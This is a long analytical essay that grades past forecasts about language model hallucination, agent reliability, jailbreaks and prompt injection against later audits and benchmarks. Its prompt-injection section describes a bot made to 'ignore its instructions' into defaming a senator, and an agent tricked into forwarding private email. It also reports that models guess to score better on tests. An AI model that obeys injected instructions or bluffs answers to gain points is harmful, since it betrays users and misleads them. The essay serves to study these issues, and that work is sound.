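Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. One explanation is that a long task consists of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. If so, agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, which is the part of LeCun's argument that held up best.

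People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

Ord revised his view in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that added a second parameter, k, to describe how the failure rate changes during a task. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon supports the revision. This ratio should be 3.1 if the failure rate is constant and 6.6 if k = 0.6, and it ranged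 from 4.6 to 10.7 for the models from o3 to those of early 2026.

The revision makes a large difference to dependable work. The table applies both versions to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 h 45 min |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

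The bottom row is very uncertain. Ord pointed out that the curves from Hamilton and METR fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20.

The revision is disputed. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length can't show whether the failure rate falls within a task. If each task has its own constant rate and some tasks are harder than others, agents tend to fail the harder ones earlier, which makes the combined curve look as if the rate were falling. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two cases. With a constant rate, two runs should both succeed about as often as a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. In METR's older data, two runs both succeeded more often than that for five leading models, which is evidence against a falling rate. In the newer data, the result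 depended on how METR had obtained the times humans need for the tasks, and the test relies on assumptions that can't be checked with these data.

Whichever version is right, the curve describes one agent at one moment. It doesn't show how quickly the failure rate will fall from one model to the next, which is what forecasters in 2023 needed to know. GPT-4's half-life was a few minutes, and GPT-6 Astra's was about a working week. Exponential decay with task length did not prevent this improvement because the half-life was growing exponentially.

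### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) concluded in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a *calibrated* model would make up arbitrary facts even if its training text contained no errors. Arbitrary facts are those that nobody can work out from a rule, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. A model is calibrated, roughly, if it produces each kind of statement as often as real text does.

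Suppose a training set contains a million true statements about people's lunches, and 200,000 of them report a lunch that appears nowhere else in the set. That 20% share is a good estimate of how often the next true statement would concern a lunch the model has never seen, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model must therefore devote about 20% of its statements to unseen lunches. But it can't tell which of those lunches took place, and the plausible ones that didn't far outnumber the ones that did, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

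In its simplest form, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7 ÷ √n

where n is the number of training statements, and it holds with 99% probability. If there are a million possible false lunches for each real one, the last two terms take off only 0.03 and 0.7 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate in at least 19.3% of its statements about lunches.

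The bound requires that unseen statements be equally likely to be true on average and that no single unseen fact be very probable. *Innovation* (2026), which derives further bounds of this kind, notes that without the assumption about probabilities, the bound becomes trivial once the training set is large enough.

A model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. One that only repeats its training statements never hallucinates in this setting, but it is badly calibrated because it gives no probability to the 20% of true statements it hasn't seen. The paper therefore supports a much less gloomy forecast than a reader would take from its title alone. Kalai and Vempala wrote that their result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", since developers already used later training to reduce hallucination, which also made models less calibrated.

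The paper implies that errors about rarely mentioned facts should be the hardest to remove. It gives no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent references to articles, since most articles appear many times in the training text, in CVs, indexes and other papers' references. Kalai and Vempala thought that invented references might have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. If the same is true of well-known court decisions, some of the most damaging false statements on record were not mathematically inevitable. Later tests also fit the theory, with leading models close to perfect on simple, often repeated facts and much weaker on obscure ones.

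### Why models guess

The 2025 paper from OpenAI, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with two colleagues, extends the argument to questions and to answers of "I don't know". It compares writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, using a test in which half the statements are true and half are random false ones. Any language model can take this test by accepting the statements it gives a probability above some threshold. The paper proves that the model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate on the test, apart from small corrections and a term for miscalibration.

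The factor of two is there because true statements make up half the test. If a model can't recognise 20% of the true birthdays and rejects them, it misjudges 10% of all the statements, and doubling that gives 20%. The 2025 bound is also much tighter. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the 2023 formula would subtract 300 ÷ 364, or 82 percentage points, and leave nothing of the 20%. The 2025 formula subtracts about half a point.

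The comparison also applies beyond arbitrary facts. Models rarely misspell words, because valid and invalid spellings are easy to tell apart. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted letters because it was a poor model for that task, and a better model counted them correctly. Contrary to LeCun's theory, the paper also argues that writing one word at a time is not the root of the problem, since people speak one word at a time too.

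As in the 2023 paper, the bound applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training, which rewards matching the frequencies of real text. OpenAI describes a trivial system that avoids the bound. It answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it makes no errors but isn't calibrated.

According to the paper, finished chatbots still make things up because of how they are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by declining, so it scores better if it always guesses. Of ten popular tests that OpenAI examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

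The paper proposes deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold t in the instructions. A model gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

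This account has held up well since 2025. Google's leading models made far fewer false statements on AA-Omniscience, mainly by declining to answer more often, which the theory says developers can train models to do. The benchmark's net score deducts one point for each false answer, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 50%. But OpenAI's own GPT-6.2 Astra still guessed often on that test more than a year after the paper came out, so knowing the cause was not enough to remove it. A company may also prefer a model that answers more, however tests are graded.

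### Errors on infinitely many questions

Another family of proofs appeared in 2024 and reached a stronger conclusion. Xu and colleagues used the theory of computation to show that, for some possible set of right answers, every language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) replied to these proofs in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They did not dispute the theorem but denied that it explains the errors people actually see.

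A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail very rarely in use. For example, if all possible questions are numbered and users ask the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8 and so on, a model that answers only the first 20 correctly will fail about once in a million times. Suzuki and colleagues proved that, even in the setting where Xu and colleagues' theorem holds, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero with enough training data of good enough quality.

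Their proof is hard to put into practice because it relies on a program that memorises question and answer pairs, and it needs training data that covers almost every short question anyone might ask. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are more than 10²⁹ possible inputs of 20 characters. They acknowledge that the amount of data can be huge, and they assume that every answer in it is acceptable. They also treat Kalai and Vempala's result as a different problem, so their reply doesn't weaken the bound from facts seen once. It does undermine the inference from "infinitely many errors" to "errors that matter", which some researchers and journalists had made when they wrote that people would have to live with hallucination.

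### Limits on safeguards

In April 2023, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues made the corresponding argument about safeguards in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. They prove that however small training makes the badly behaved part's share, some input can bring out the bad behaviour, as long as the share is above zero and the two parts differ enough to tell apart. Neither standing instructions to behave well nor choosing the best-behaved of several answers changes this conclusion.

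The theorem predicts that jailbreaks will continue to exist for any model whose training weakens bad behaviour without removing it, and this prediction has held so far.

The theoretical result concerns only whether an attack exists, and gives no figure for the time, skill or money an attacker needs. It holds whether an attack takes minutes or hours, so nobody could have used it to predict the rise in effort that the UK AI Security Institute later measured. Part of that rise came from monitoring, a separate defence that can cut off a conversation. A limit on the model's own behaviour doesn't determine how well the model and a monitor work together.

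Later theory has moved a little closer to questions of degree. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) examines how much a model's behaviour can improve for a given amount of change to the model, and finds that picking the best of several answers comes close to the limit. This result concerns how much a developer must change the model to improve it, but a forecast about jailbreaks also depends on how much effort an attack takes.

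### "Cannot reach zero" and "will stay frequent"

The arguments differ in whether they imply anything about how often models fail.

| Argument | Can failures reach zero? | How frequent will they be? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, compounding errors | Not without a major redesign | Nearly every long answer will be wrong | Wrong, unless chain of thought counts as a major redesign |
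| Kalai and Vempala, facts seen once | Not in a calibrated model | At least about the share of facts seen once | Stands, but later training can avoid its condition |
| Xu and colleagues, computation | No | No figure | Stands, but the failures could be very rare |
| Wolf and colleagues, safeguards | Not while any bad behaviour remains | No figure | Jailbreaks persist, at a much higher cost for some systems |

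Only LeCun made a forecast in the ordinary sense. He predicted what would happen to real systems, and in one version by when, so events could count against his prediction, and they did. Kalai and Vempala proved a conditional statement whose condition developers were already violating when the paper appeared. Wolf and colleagues' theorem supports a forecast that jailbreaks will continue, which few people doubted in 2023, but not that they will stay easy.

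To predict a real chatbot's hallucination rate from Kalai and Vempala's bound, a forecaster in 2023 would have had to estimate how many of the users' questions concern facts that appear only once in the training data, and how often the developer would let the model decline to answer. The second estimate depends on what companies think their customers want, which can't be derived from a theorem about language models.

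## Predictions by journalists, developers and online forums

Journalists, software developers and forum users based their forecasts mostly on what they had seen language models do, whereas theorists tried to work out what the models could never do. Journalists cared most about false news and fact-checking, and developers about prompt injection. Forum users made predictions on a wide range of topics and occasionally gave probabilities.

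### Would chatbots stop spreading false news?

Every December, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, asks people in the industry for their predictions for the next year. It published Crovitz's forecast that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024.

Crovitz's company, NewsGuard, had given ChatGPT and Google's Bard a sample of false news claims from its database, and they spread the falsehoods between 80% and 98% of the time. Crovitz expected better because AI companies earn money by licensing models to businesses and governments that insist on trustworthy information. He argued that social media companies had no such incentive, because false stories that hold people's attention bring in advertising. The proposed bet on Suleyman's forecast also gave him confidence.

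Crovitz also thought developers already had a remedy. Microsoft had licensed NewsGuard's ratings of news sites and its catalogue of false claims for its chatbot, Copilot. He said Copilot then often cited highly rated sources and identified catalogued claims as false. He was promoting his own product, but the claim can be tested.

NewsGuard kept testing chatbots and published *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* in 2025. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, quotes the review in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 but none in August 2025, after they began searching the web in real time.

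The rate at which chatbots spread false claims nearly doubled in the year after August 2024, so it can't have been much above 50% that month. If NewsGuard's tests are comparable, that was much lower than the 80% to 98% of 2023. Crovitz was right about 2024 on a lenient reading, but part of the improvement disappeared the following year.

The drop in refusals explains only some of that reversal. If chatbots had gone from answering 69% of the questions to answering all of them, with the same error rate when they answered, the share of false responses would have risen by 45%, but it nearly doubled. Perhaps they used to decline the questions they were most likely to get wrong, or perhaps web search led them to unreliable pages. Either way, Crovitz had overlooked a competing incentive, since customers also want a chatbot to give them an answer.

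### The broadcasters' audit

The EBU's own study, led by the BBC, is larger. In late May and early June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They worked in 14 languages and asked each assistant to use their broadcaster's reporting where possible. They then marked 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialization (adding a judgement that the source doesn't contain).

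They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), ahead of accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's results considerably raised the overall share of answers with a significant issue, which would be about 34% without them. The share with accuracy issues was similar for all four assistants, at 18% to 22%.

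Those accuracy figures are very close to one of OpenAI's. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o by default, and OpenAI's automatic grader had found a major error in 20.6% of that model's responses to everyday prompts. The two tests used different questions and definitions, so some of the agreement is luck, but it makes OpenAI's figure harder to dismiss as marketing. The audit was already dated when the EBU published it, because two months earlier OpenAI had released GPT-5, which made far fewer major errors in OpenAI's test.

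Difficulty varied widely between questions. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Assistants often mixed old and new reports. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

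The BBC had run a similar audit six months earlier, so its own results show some change over time.

| BBC answers with a significant issue | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion and fact not kept apart | 12% | 3% |

The BBC marked 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The overall fall is too large to be due to chance. The fall in accuracy problems could be due to chance, because two samples of this size would differ by six points or more about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. ChatGPT's accuracy didn't improve, which is unsurprising because it ran on GPT-4o both times.

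The audit gives little support to Crovitz's remedy. If Copilot was still using NewsGuard's data in 2025, the data did not make it noticeably more accurate than its rivals. Copilot handled quotations better, though, with significant problems in 4% of the answers where it quoted someone, compared with 20% for Gemini.

### Answering a question and checking a claim

Most of the EBU's questions tested what an assistant said in its own words. Checking is a different skill, which requires the assistant to judge whether a claim someone else supplies is true. NewsGuard's test comes closer to this, but its 2023 version used only false claims, so a chatbot that rejected every claim would have scored perfectly despite being useless to a newsroom.

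Assistants also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a true premise. Two NASA astronauts were stuck in space for nine months instead of the planned eight days. When broadcasters asked assistants why in 2025, Gemini told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that this was a misconception and suggested that the user had been misled by science fiction or misinformation. In 2022, InstructGPT had instead accepted a false premise, a wrong date for Columbus's voyage.

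A fair test would therefore mix true and false claims and report both kinds of error. In a hypothetical test with 50 of each, a checker might catch 45 of the false claims and wrongly reject 15 of the true ones. It would have caught 90% of the false claims, but a quarter of its 60 "false" verdicts would be wrong, so an editor who saw only the 90% figure would trust it too much.

Newer audits suggest that the problem has changed. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started its own benchmark. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, points to a "confidence problem", and its title suggests that a chatbot shouldn't be judged by one day's answers.

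Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from about 7% a year earlier. In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting its 45% figure, which was based on answers that were by then more than a year old.

A forecast that chatbots would become more accurate about the news by 2026 was right on a lenient reading. On a strict reading, a newsroom would have to be able to rely on a chatbot's verdict without checking it. Newsrooms could not do that in 2025, and the 2026 audits give no reason to think this has changed.

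### Willison's warnings about prompt injection

Some developers worried about prompt injection, in which text given to a model overrides its instructions. In September 2022, a Twitter user told a bot that promoted remote work to ignore its instructions, and the bot accused a US senator of being a serial killer. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that his amusement at such attacks was turning to "genuine concern".

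He was concerned because he knew how to stop the older attacks that this one resembled. In an *SQL injection*, a visitor types text into a website's form and the site's database runs it as a command. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no equivalent separation, because they receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of words, and either may contain an order in plain English.

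Another engineer, known online as glyph, went further in a reply that Willison quoted. Glyph argued that developers can stop the older attacks by correcting the syntax mistakes those attacks exploit, but can't stop hidden instructions to a language model this way because ordinary language has no formal syntax to correct.

Willison also explained that a filter that works 99% of the time isn't good enough because attacks, unlike accidents, are deliberately repeated. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63%. Each new version of a model might also process text in subtly different ways, so developers would have to test their defences again.

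Auto-GPT came out about six months later. By then, Willison (2023) was arguing in *Prompt injection* that access to tools turned prompt injection from a curiosity into a dangerous vulnerability. An attacker might trick an assistant that can read and send email into forwarding private messages to a stranger, whereas tricking a translation program into talking like a pirate does no harm. He recommended showing users the full text that a model receives and asking for their approval before the model does anything risky.

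Most of this describes the present and isn't a forecast. In January 2025, before listing some predictions for a podcast, Willison wrote that he had "never been brave enough" to make any in public. But his argument implies that partial defences will keep failing against determined attackers as long as models read instructions and data together, and this forecast has not yet been refuted.

In 2022 he hoped that AI companies would find a clean way to separate the two. GPT-4 had a separate place for a developer's instructions, but by April 2023 he had found a prompt that bypassed this separation.

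Sam Altman agreed with Willison that prompt injection was hard to prevent. In a remark that Willison reposted in May 2023, Altman said that stopping it every time would need "a whole new paradigm", and that language models might never suit certain purposes. Less than a month later in Delhi, he forecast that people would stop talking about hallucination within about two years. His assessment of prompt injection, which included no deadline, was much more accurate than his forecast about hallucination.

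Defences have improved more than readers of the early posts might expect. In June 2026 Willison described a public challenge in which 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and failed to extract its secret. He thought that training models to resist these attacks was working, although in September 2022 he published a post called *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*. Strictly, that title still holds, because the attacks are harder but nobody has ruled them out.

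In August, Anthropic reported that none of 720 attacks had succeeded against its coding agent in "auto mode", where software decides which of the agent's actions to block. If the attacks were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the attacks covered only 72 scenarios, and if attacks in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the upper limit is closer to 4%. Willison asked for more independent confirmation.

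The same announcement undercut one of his own recommendations from 2023, to ask the user for approval, which is a weak defence if the user has grown used to clicking "yes". Anthropic had recruited 1,053 paid testers and included one clearly dangerous command among the requests they were asked to approve. Only 13.6% of them refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands.

Willison has done worse with predictions of specific events. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) admitted that about twice a year he predicted an attack big enough to make the news, and that it hadn't happened yet. He repeated the prediction for 2026, comparing the failure he expected to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which followed years of getting away with unsafe practices. In August he still hoped to be proved wrong by the end of the year,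 so he evidently didn't count July's break-in at Hugging Face as the attack he had predicted.

He could predict from older software flaws that the vulnerability would remain unfixed. He had much less basis for predicting when somebody would use it to do spectacular damage, because that also depends on what criminals want and how many people connect agents to things worth stealing.

### A disagreement about letter puzzles

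*2023 in AI predictions* is a list by Jessica Taylor, who collects forecasts and revisits them when they fall due. One of her own forecasts concerned a puzzle that asks for a sequence of 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. She thought models might solve this puzzle by July 2025 but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy.

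A commenter who refers to himself as Paul tried it on ChatGPT. The model first used letters instead of words, then produced 18 words instead of 20, and got it right on the third attempt. He proposed a harder puzzle, which was to fill a 4 × 4 grid with letters so that

- one row and one column each contain the same letter four times,
- a second column contains the same letter three times,
- every other row and column has four different letters.

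One solution has the rows AAAA, ABCD, ABDE and ABEC. ChatGPT failed to solve the puzzle. Paul gave a 70% chance that an agent built on a language model would solve it by the end of 2024. Taylor had kept seven similar puzzles offline so that no model could learn them. She expected the best model would probably solve fewer than four of the eight.

These forecasts are about slightly different events, and both could have come true if an agent had solved the grid and little else. But Paul and Taylor did disagree about the chance of at least four solutions, which Taylor put below 50%. If Paul had given each of the eight puzzles a 70% chance, he would have put it at 94% if the puzzles were independent, or 70% if they were so alike that a model would solve all or none.

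Paul also said in advance that he would change his views if the 70% forecast proved wrong. Taylor said that four solutions might persuade her that short-term progress was about 1.6 times as fast as she would otherwise have thought. Few of the executives who made predictions in 2023 said what results would change their views.

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged her word-puzzle forecast false and wrote that she had "underestimated LLM progress, especially from reasoning models". This was stricter than her wording required. The forecast included the phrase "something nearby", so she could have kept looking for a puzzle that models couldn't do.

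She didn't mark the grid there. Paul was probably right, because reasoning models were available by late 2024 and they suit this kind of puzzle. They can write out a grid, notice a repeated letter and try again. If he was right, he earns a baseline score of +49. He would have scored −74 if no agent had solved the grid in time.

### Mostly overestimates, but of what?

*2025 in AI predictions* evaluates twelve forecasts about 2025. Nine overestimated AI, Taylor's own underestimated it, one was partly correct, and one was correct. In the correct one, Gary Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks he and Miles Brundage had agreed on. One of the failures, a 60% forecast that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, has a baseline score of −32.

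Taylor warned that people who make bold predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. A commenter had raised a similar objection to her 2023 list, which at first included almost no one who expected slow progress. She replied that slow progress had seemed like the default view to her, and added several sceptics to the list.

Another reason not to apply her result to the forecasters of 2022 and 2023 is that eleven of the twelve forecasts are from 2024 and 2025. The only one from the earlier years is her own, and it erred in the other direction.

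The list's forecasts of how long agents can work alone have done better. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimate passed eight hours in February at a 50% success rate, but was still about an hour and a half at an 80% rate. Ryan Greenblatt expected a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. GPT-6 Astra had reached about one week by November 2026, so at the latest pace METR measured, agents would reach two weeks in early 2027. Both men extended a measured trend, while most of the failed forecasts on the list predicted a dramatic event.

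### One writer's timeline from 2022

A user of the same forum wrote a year-by-year timeline of predictions in 2022 and graded it three years later in *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025). Some entries are about the writer's own life, and those about AI fall into two groups.

The writer did badly at predicting what AI would be able to do. The writer predicted that by the end of 2023 an AI would be able to play a randomly chosen computer game and usually win at least one of its built-in awards. This forecast about agents got an F, because the writer thought that AI still couldn't fully do this in 2025. The prediction that an AI would fool an ordinary judge in a ten-minute conversation by the end of 2022 got a D−. The exception was a prediction that AI would reach expert level on the MATH benchmark by the end of 2023, which got a B+ because the record reached 84.3%.

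Predictions about how people would respond did much better. The predictions of lawsuits over AI trained on artists' work, companies replacing customer-support staff, and teachers and students automating schoolwork all got an A or A+. The writer concluded that progress had been slower than expected.

The grades are lenient. The writer gave an A+ to the prediction that by 2023 an AI could write a mostly consistent book from a page of instructions, citing a novella that was about 95% machine-written. A commenter objected that a human author had guided the book with months of feedback. The writer also gave an A to the prediction that someone trying to halt AI development would commit a crime, but lowered it to a D+ after other readers protested.

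### An investor's annual scorecard

The State of AI Report, an annual review from the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) lists five of the 2022 predictions as correct, one as partly correct and three as wrong. Of the 2023 predictions, it lists five as correct, two as partly correct and three as wrong. None of the 19 predictions mentions hallucination or jailbreaks, though four concern agents or safety more broadly.

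| Edition | Prediction for the next 12 months | Its own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Over $100 million goes to organisations dedicated to AI alignment | Hit |
| 2022 | An elected politician backs regulating AI laboratories like biosafety laboratories | Miss |
| 2023 | Self-improving agents far surpass the best results in a complex environment | Miss |
| 2023 | Global AI governance makes little progress beyond voluntary commitments | Hit |

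The prediction about agents clearly failed, and Metaculus's users had been right to doubt something similar a few months earlier. Counting the prediction about alignment (the effort to make AI do what people intend) as correct looks generous. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) cites as evidence up to $4 billion raised by Anthropic, but few people would call Anthropic an organisation dedicated to alignment, since it does a lot of safety research but also builds and sells some of the most capable models.

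State of AI Report comes from an investor that marks its own forecasts and so has an obvious reason to be lenient. The report tells readers to treat its partial hits with suspicion and promises never to edit a prediction's wording after publication. Yet its scorecard notes that the 2024 edition broadened one prediction from 2023, about a large AI company acquiring a chip company, to "acquires or builds", and it counts the prediction as a hit. If that prediction and the alignment prediction both count as misses, the hits for the two years fall from ten of 19 to eight.

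## Which forecasters and which kinds of reasoning did best

On a strict reading of the predictions, users of forecasting platforms have the best record on language model reliability and executives the worst. On a lenient reading, researchers have the best record. Under both readings, whether people predicted change or persistence mattered more than which group they belonged to. The forecasts are too few and too closely connected to show that any group has more skill than another.

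### Thirty-three forecasts

The table covers forecasts from 2022 and 2023 that concern at least one of the four weaknesses and that events have already tested, at least in part. "Practitioner" means journalists, developers, forum users and the investors behind the State of AI Report. The reasoning column uses these labels:

- *Trend*: the forecaster extended a series of measurements.
- *Mechanism*: the forecaster argued from how models work or learn.
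- *Experience*: similar flaws had lasted before.
- *Incentive*: somebody had a strong reason to find a fix.
- *Limit*: the flaw follows from the design, so no amount of tuning can remove it.

A dash means that an individual gave little or no argument, or that a crowd's reasons are unknown. Crowds that gave a median date are marked "too early" or "too late" instead of right or wrong, because they thought the event was equally likely to happen before or after that date.

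| Group | Forecast | Weakness | Reasoning | Strict | Lenient | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Sutskever: human feedback may end hallucination | False statements | Mechanism | Wrong | Can't be scored | |
| Executive | Gates: invented facts "largely fixed" | False statements | Incentive | Wrong | Wrong | |
| Executive | Altman: hallucination much better | False statements | Mechanism | Wrong | Right | |
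| Executive | Altman: people stop talking about it | False statements | Mechanism | Wrong | Wrong | |
| Executive | Suleyman: hallucination "largely eliminated" | False statements | – | Wrong | Right | |
| Executive | Palihapitiya: tiny teams rebuild business software | Agents | – | Wrong | Wrong | |
| Executive | Altman: stopping prompt injection needs a new paradigm | Safeguards | Limit | Not yet refuted | Not yet refuted | |
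| Executive | Orlick: gradual improvement | False statements | Incentive | Right | Right | |
| Executive | Daniela Amodei: some errors remain | False statements | Mechanism | Right | Right | |
| Researcher | Marcus: GPT-4 hallucinates, jailbreaks work | False statements, safeguards | Experience | Right | Right | |
| Researcher | Marcus: GPT-4 won't connect reliably to other programs | Agents | Experience | Probably wrong | Right | |
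| Researcher | Marcus: GPT-5 and GPT-6 hallucinate | False statements | Experience | Doubtful | Right | |
| Researcher | LeCun: human feedback isn't enough | False statements | Limit | Not yet refuted | Not yet refuted | |
| Researcher | LeCun: errors compound in long answers | False statements | Limit | Wrong | Not yet refuted | |
| Researcher | Bowman: significant improvement | False statements | Mechanism | Right | Right | |
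| Researcher | Kolter: no obvious fix for jailbreaks | Safeguards | – | Not yet refuted | Not yet refuted | |
| Researcher | Bender: hallucination "isn't fixable" | False statements | Limit | Undecided | Not yet refuted | |
| Researcher | Bender: remaining errors will be obscure | False statements | Mechanism | Probably right | Right | |
| Researcher | Wolf and colleagues: jailbreaks persist | Safeguards | Limit | Not yet refuted | Not yet refuted | |
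| Platform | Fivefold cut in hallucination by June 2025 | False statements | – | Wrong | Wrong | 72% |
| Platform | Significant gain in factual accuracy | False statements | – | Too late | Too late | 50% by November 2024 |
| Platform | Hallucination fixed by end of 2025 | False statements | – | Right | Right | 33% |
| Platform | Agent improves itself by July 2023 | Agents | – | Right | Right | 12% |
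| Platform | Model passes a replication test before 2025 | Agents | – | Right | Right | 18% |
| Platform | Someone does serious harm with an agent | Agents | – | Too early | Probably too early | 50% by May 2024 |
| Survey | AI builds a website that takes payments | Agents | – | Probably too late | Probably too late | 50% by 2028 |
| Survey | AI retrains a language model | Agents | – | Probably too late | Probably too late | 50% by 2028 |
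| Survey | AI writes a machine-learning paper | Agents | – | Too late | Too late | 50% by about 2042 |
| Practitioner | Willison: partial defences against prompt injection fail | Safeguards | Experience | Not yet refuted | Not yet refuted | |
| Practitioner | Crovitz: chatbots begin to stop making things up in 2024 | False statements, fact-checking | Incentive | Doubtful | Right | |
| Practitioner | Paul: an agent solves the letter grid by end of 2024 | Agents | – | Probably right | Probably right | 70% |
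| Practitioner | 2022 timeline: AI wins awards in any computer game | Agents | – | Wrong | Wrong | |
| Practitioner | State of AI Report: self-improving agents set records | Agents | – | Wrong | Wrong | |

The table leaves out Gates's forecast about mathematics, which isn't about any of the four weaknesses, and Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which is conditional. It also leaves out forecasts that aren't due yet, such as Gates's prediction, reported by the journalist Chloe Taylor in November 2023, that everyone would have an AI-powered personal assistant within five years.

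### How the ranking changes

The next table counts only forecasts judged right, probably right, probably wrong or wrong. It excludes the survey forecasts because they are all median dates.

| Group | Right, strict reading | Right, lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Platform users | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Researchers | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Practitioners | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
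| Executives | 2 of 8 (25%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| All | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

First and second place swap under the lenient reading, as do third and fourth. Platform users keep the same score because their questions had deadlines and, in most cases, rules, which left less room for interpretation. On the strict reading, researchers would overtake them with four out of five if Marcus's prediction that GPT-4 wouldn't connect reliably to other programs were judged correct.

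Executives did badly partly because they more often took the risk of giving a date. All six of their dated forecasts failed on the strict reading, and their two successful forecasts, Orlick's and Amodei's, had no date. Bowman and Bender gave no dates either, and Marcus tied his forecasts to the release of particular models.

The gap in accuracy between forecasts of change and forecasts of persistence is larger than most of the gaps between groups. On the strict reading, six of the eight decided forecasts that a weakness would last were right, compared with three of the twelve that predicted improvement. On the lenient reading, all eight forecasts of persistence were right, compared with six of the twelve forecasts of improvement. People who predicted persistence had an advantage because they were right if little changed, and most deadlines were two years away or less.

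### Five kinds of reasoning

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposes a scheme for classifying AI predictions and tries it on five famous cases. A simpler one is enough here.

Nobody in the table extended a measured trend, because none was available yet for false statements or for agents. Julian Schrittwieser later used METR's time horizons to predict roughly when agents would manage a full working day. Ajeya Cotra's guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was close to the trend, which gives about 22 hours if Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes doubles every 165 days for a year. Her guess proved too low because the actual pace was faster. Stuart Armstrong wrote in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that formal models predict better than experts, but that an expert still has to choose the model for unprecedented events.

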